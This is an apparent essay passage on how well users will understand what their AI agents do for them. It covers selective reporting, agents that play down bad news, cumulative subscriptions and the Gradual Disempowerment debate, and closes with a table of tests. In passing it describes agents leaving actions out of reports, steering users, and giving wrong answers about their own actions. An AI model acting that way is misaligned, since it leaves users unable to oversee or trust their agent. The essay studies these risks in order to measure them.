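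A shop owner who has never heard of rounding rules won't ask whether her AI agent changed them. A good agent would work out what she would want to know and tell her without being asked, as the law expects of a human agent. That should help a great deal, but the agent then decides which of its 400 actions to report, and she can't tell from the report whether it chose well. Even an aligned agent can misjudge this, so she would still need to check some of the actions it left out.

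*She may prefer not to be told.* That is usually reasonable, but more troubling when someone avoids information she needs. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't create wisdom they lack. If someone doesn't want to question a cherished belief, her agent could respect that wish and she could still end up badly off. Davidson, trying to make the strongest case for the disempowerment argument, imagines a world in which most people choose AI that plays down bad news even though truthful AI is available.

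One answer is to build agents that give more weight to what people would want on reflection. Byrnes considers this too, but notes that the developers would then be supplying the wisdom, and that the agent would be designed to steer its user. The user would be better informed and, in one sense, less in control. A milder version seems easier to defend, in which the agent could respect the user's wish to skip the details but ask in advance which kinds of news she always wants to hear, such as large payments or messages sent in her name.

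Another answer is that *some* people will want the truth and will keep their influence even if others lose theirs. This may be enough to prevent a total loss of human control. Byrnes replies that it isn't enough for problems that need nearly everyone's cooperation. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their assistants negotiate a treaty to end a race to the bottom, and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues.

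A user may approve each of her AI agent's suggestions without considering what they add up to. Suppose that at the start of every month the agent suggests a useful service costing £6 a month, and she approves each one. By December she has twelve subscriptions costing £72 a month, and she has spent £468 over the year (78 monthly payments of £6).

An aligned agent could solve the problem in this example by showing her a running total or asking her for a yearly budget. Other cumulative effects are harder to show. The agent could count the messages it writes to her friends, but the count wouldn't show whether the friendships had changed. Some effects are visible only across many people. If a million agents each recommend the same insurer for good reasons, every user may have an accurate explanation of her own choice without knowing that the other insurers are going out of business.

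People disagree about whether better agents would be enough to solve this last kind of problem. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that people with aligned AI would ask it where things were heading, and would change course if they didn't like the answer. One of the paper's authors conceded in reply that alignment might be enough, but worried that competition would still be hard to restrain. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's article, an author gives the example of local governments in an arms race, whose AI diplomats might negotiate a settlement or find more sophisticated ways to threaten each other. The author isn't sure which would happen, and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together.

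Another participant argues that the right kind of AI would solve the problem directly by working as an extension of the user, like an artificial leg. He admits that this is still a concept, far from a technical plan. His argument also assumes that the AI serves the user. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objects that organisations, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI. An agent aligned with a travel company's intentions could report honestly to the company but give the traveller only a receipt.

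### Which present fields are most similar

Coding agents provide the most direct evidence because programmers already delegate work to them. But programmers are unusually able to check that work, so other people may miss more of an AI's errors than programmers do.

For ordinary users, the social media feed is probably the closest precedent for an AI agent. People also use feeds for their own benefit, while the company that runs the feed has its own interests. Many users know that something selects the posts they see, but not how. An agent follows instructions and keeps a record, so its users should be able to understand more about how it makes decisions.

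Gig work also resembles delegating to an AI agent, because drivers deal with many small decisions that mean little separately. They learned most about their pay by pooling their records. Users could pool their agents' logs too, for example to find out whether a shopping agent favours certain sellers. What people know about hiring, credit and welfare decisions is a poor guide to what users will know about their own agents, since applicants and claimants never delegated those decisions. It is a better guide to what people will know when they are affected by somebody else's agent.

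### What would confirm or refute the forecast

The likeliest outcome seems to be a partial one. Most users will know that an agent is acting for them and roughly what they asked it to do, but many won't know about its side effects, the options it rejected or the total of what they have handed over. Several observations could show whether that is right:

| What to observe | Result that would support the forecast | Result that would count against it |
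|---|---|---|
| Users list the payments, messages and deletions their agent made yesterday, and researchers check the log | Most users miss more than half, even after a year of use | Most users name nearly all of them |
| Researchers plant harmless errors in agents' work | Experienced users catch no more than beginners | Users catch more as they gain experience |
| A company changes what its agent may do without asking | A month later, few users know which setting they have | Most users know, and some have changed it |
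| Independent testers compare agents' answers about their own actions with the logs | Wrong answers stay common, or users rarely ask | Wrong answers become rare, and users ask often |
| Shopping agents list rejected options and any payments from sellers | Few companies offer the list, or few users open it | Users open it and sometimes overrule the agent |
| Recipients say whether an agent or a person wrote a message | They do little better than guessing | They can usually tell, or a label tells them |

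Researchers could start with the recall test, because the logs already exist. They could also ask about a few plausible actions that the agent never took, to identify users who say yes to everything.
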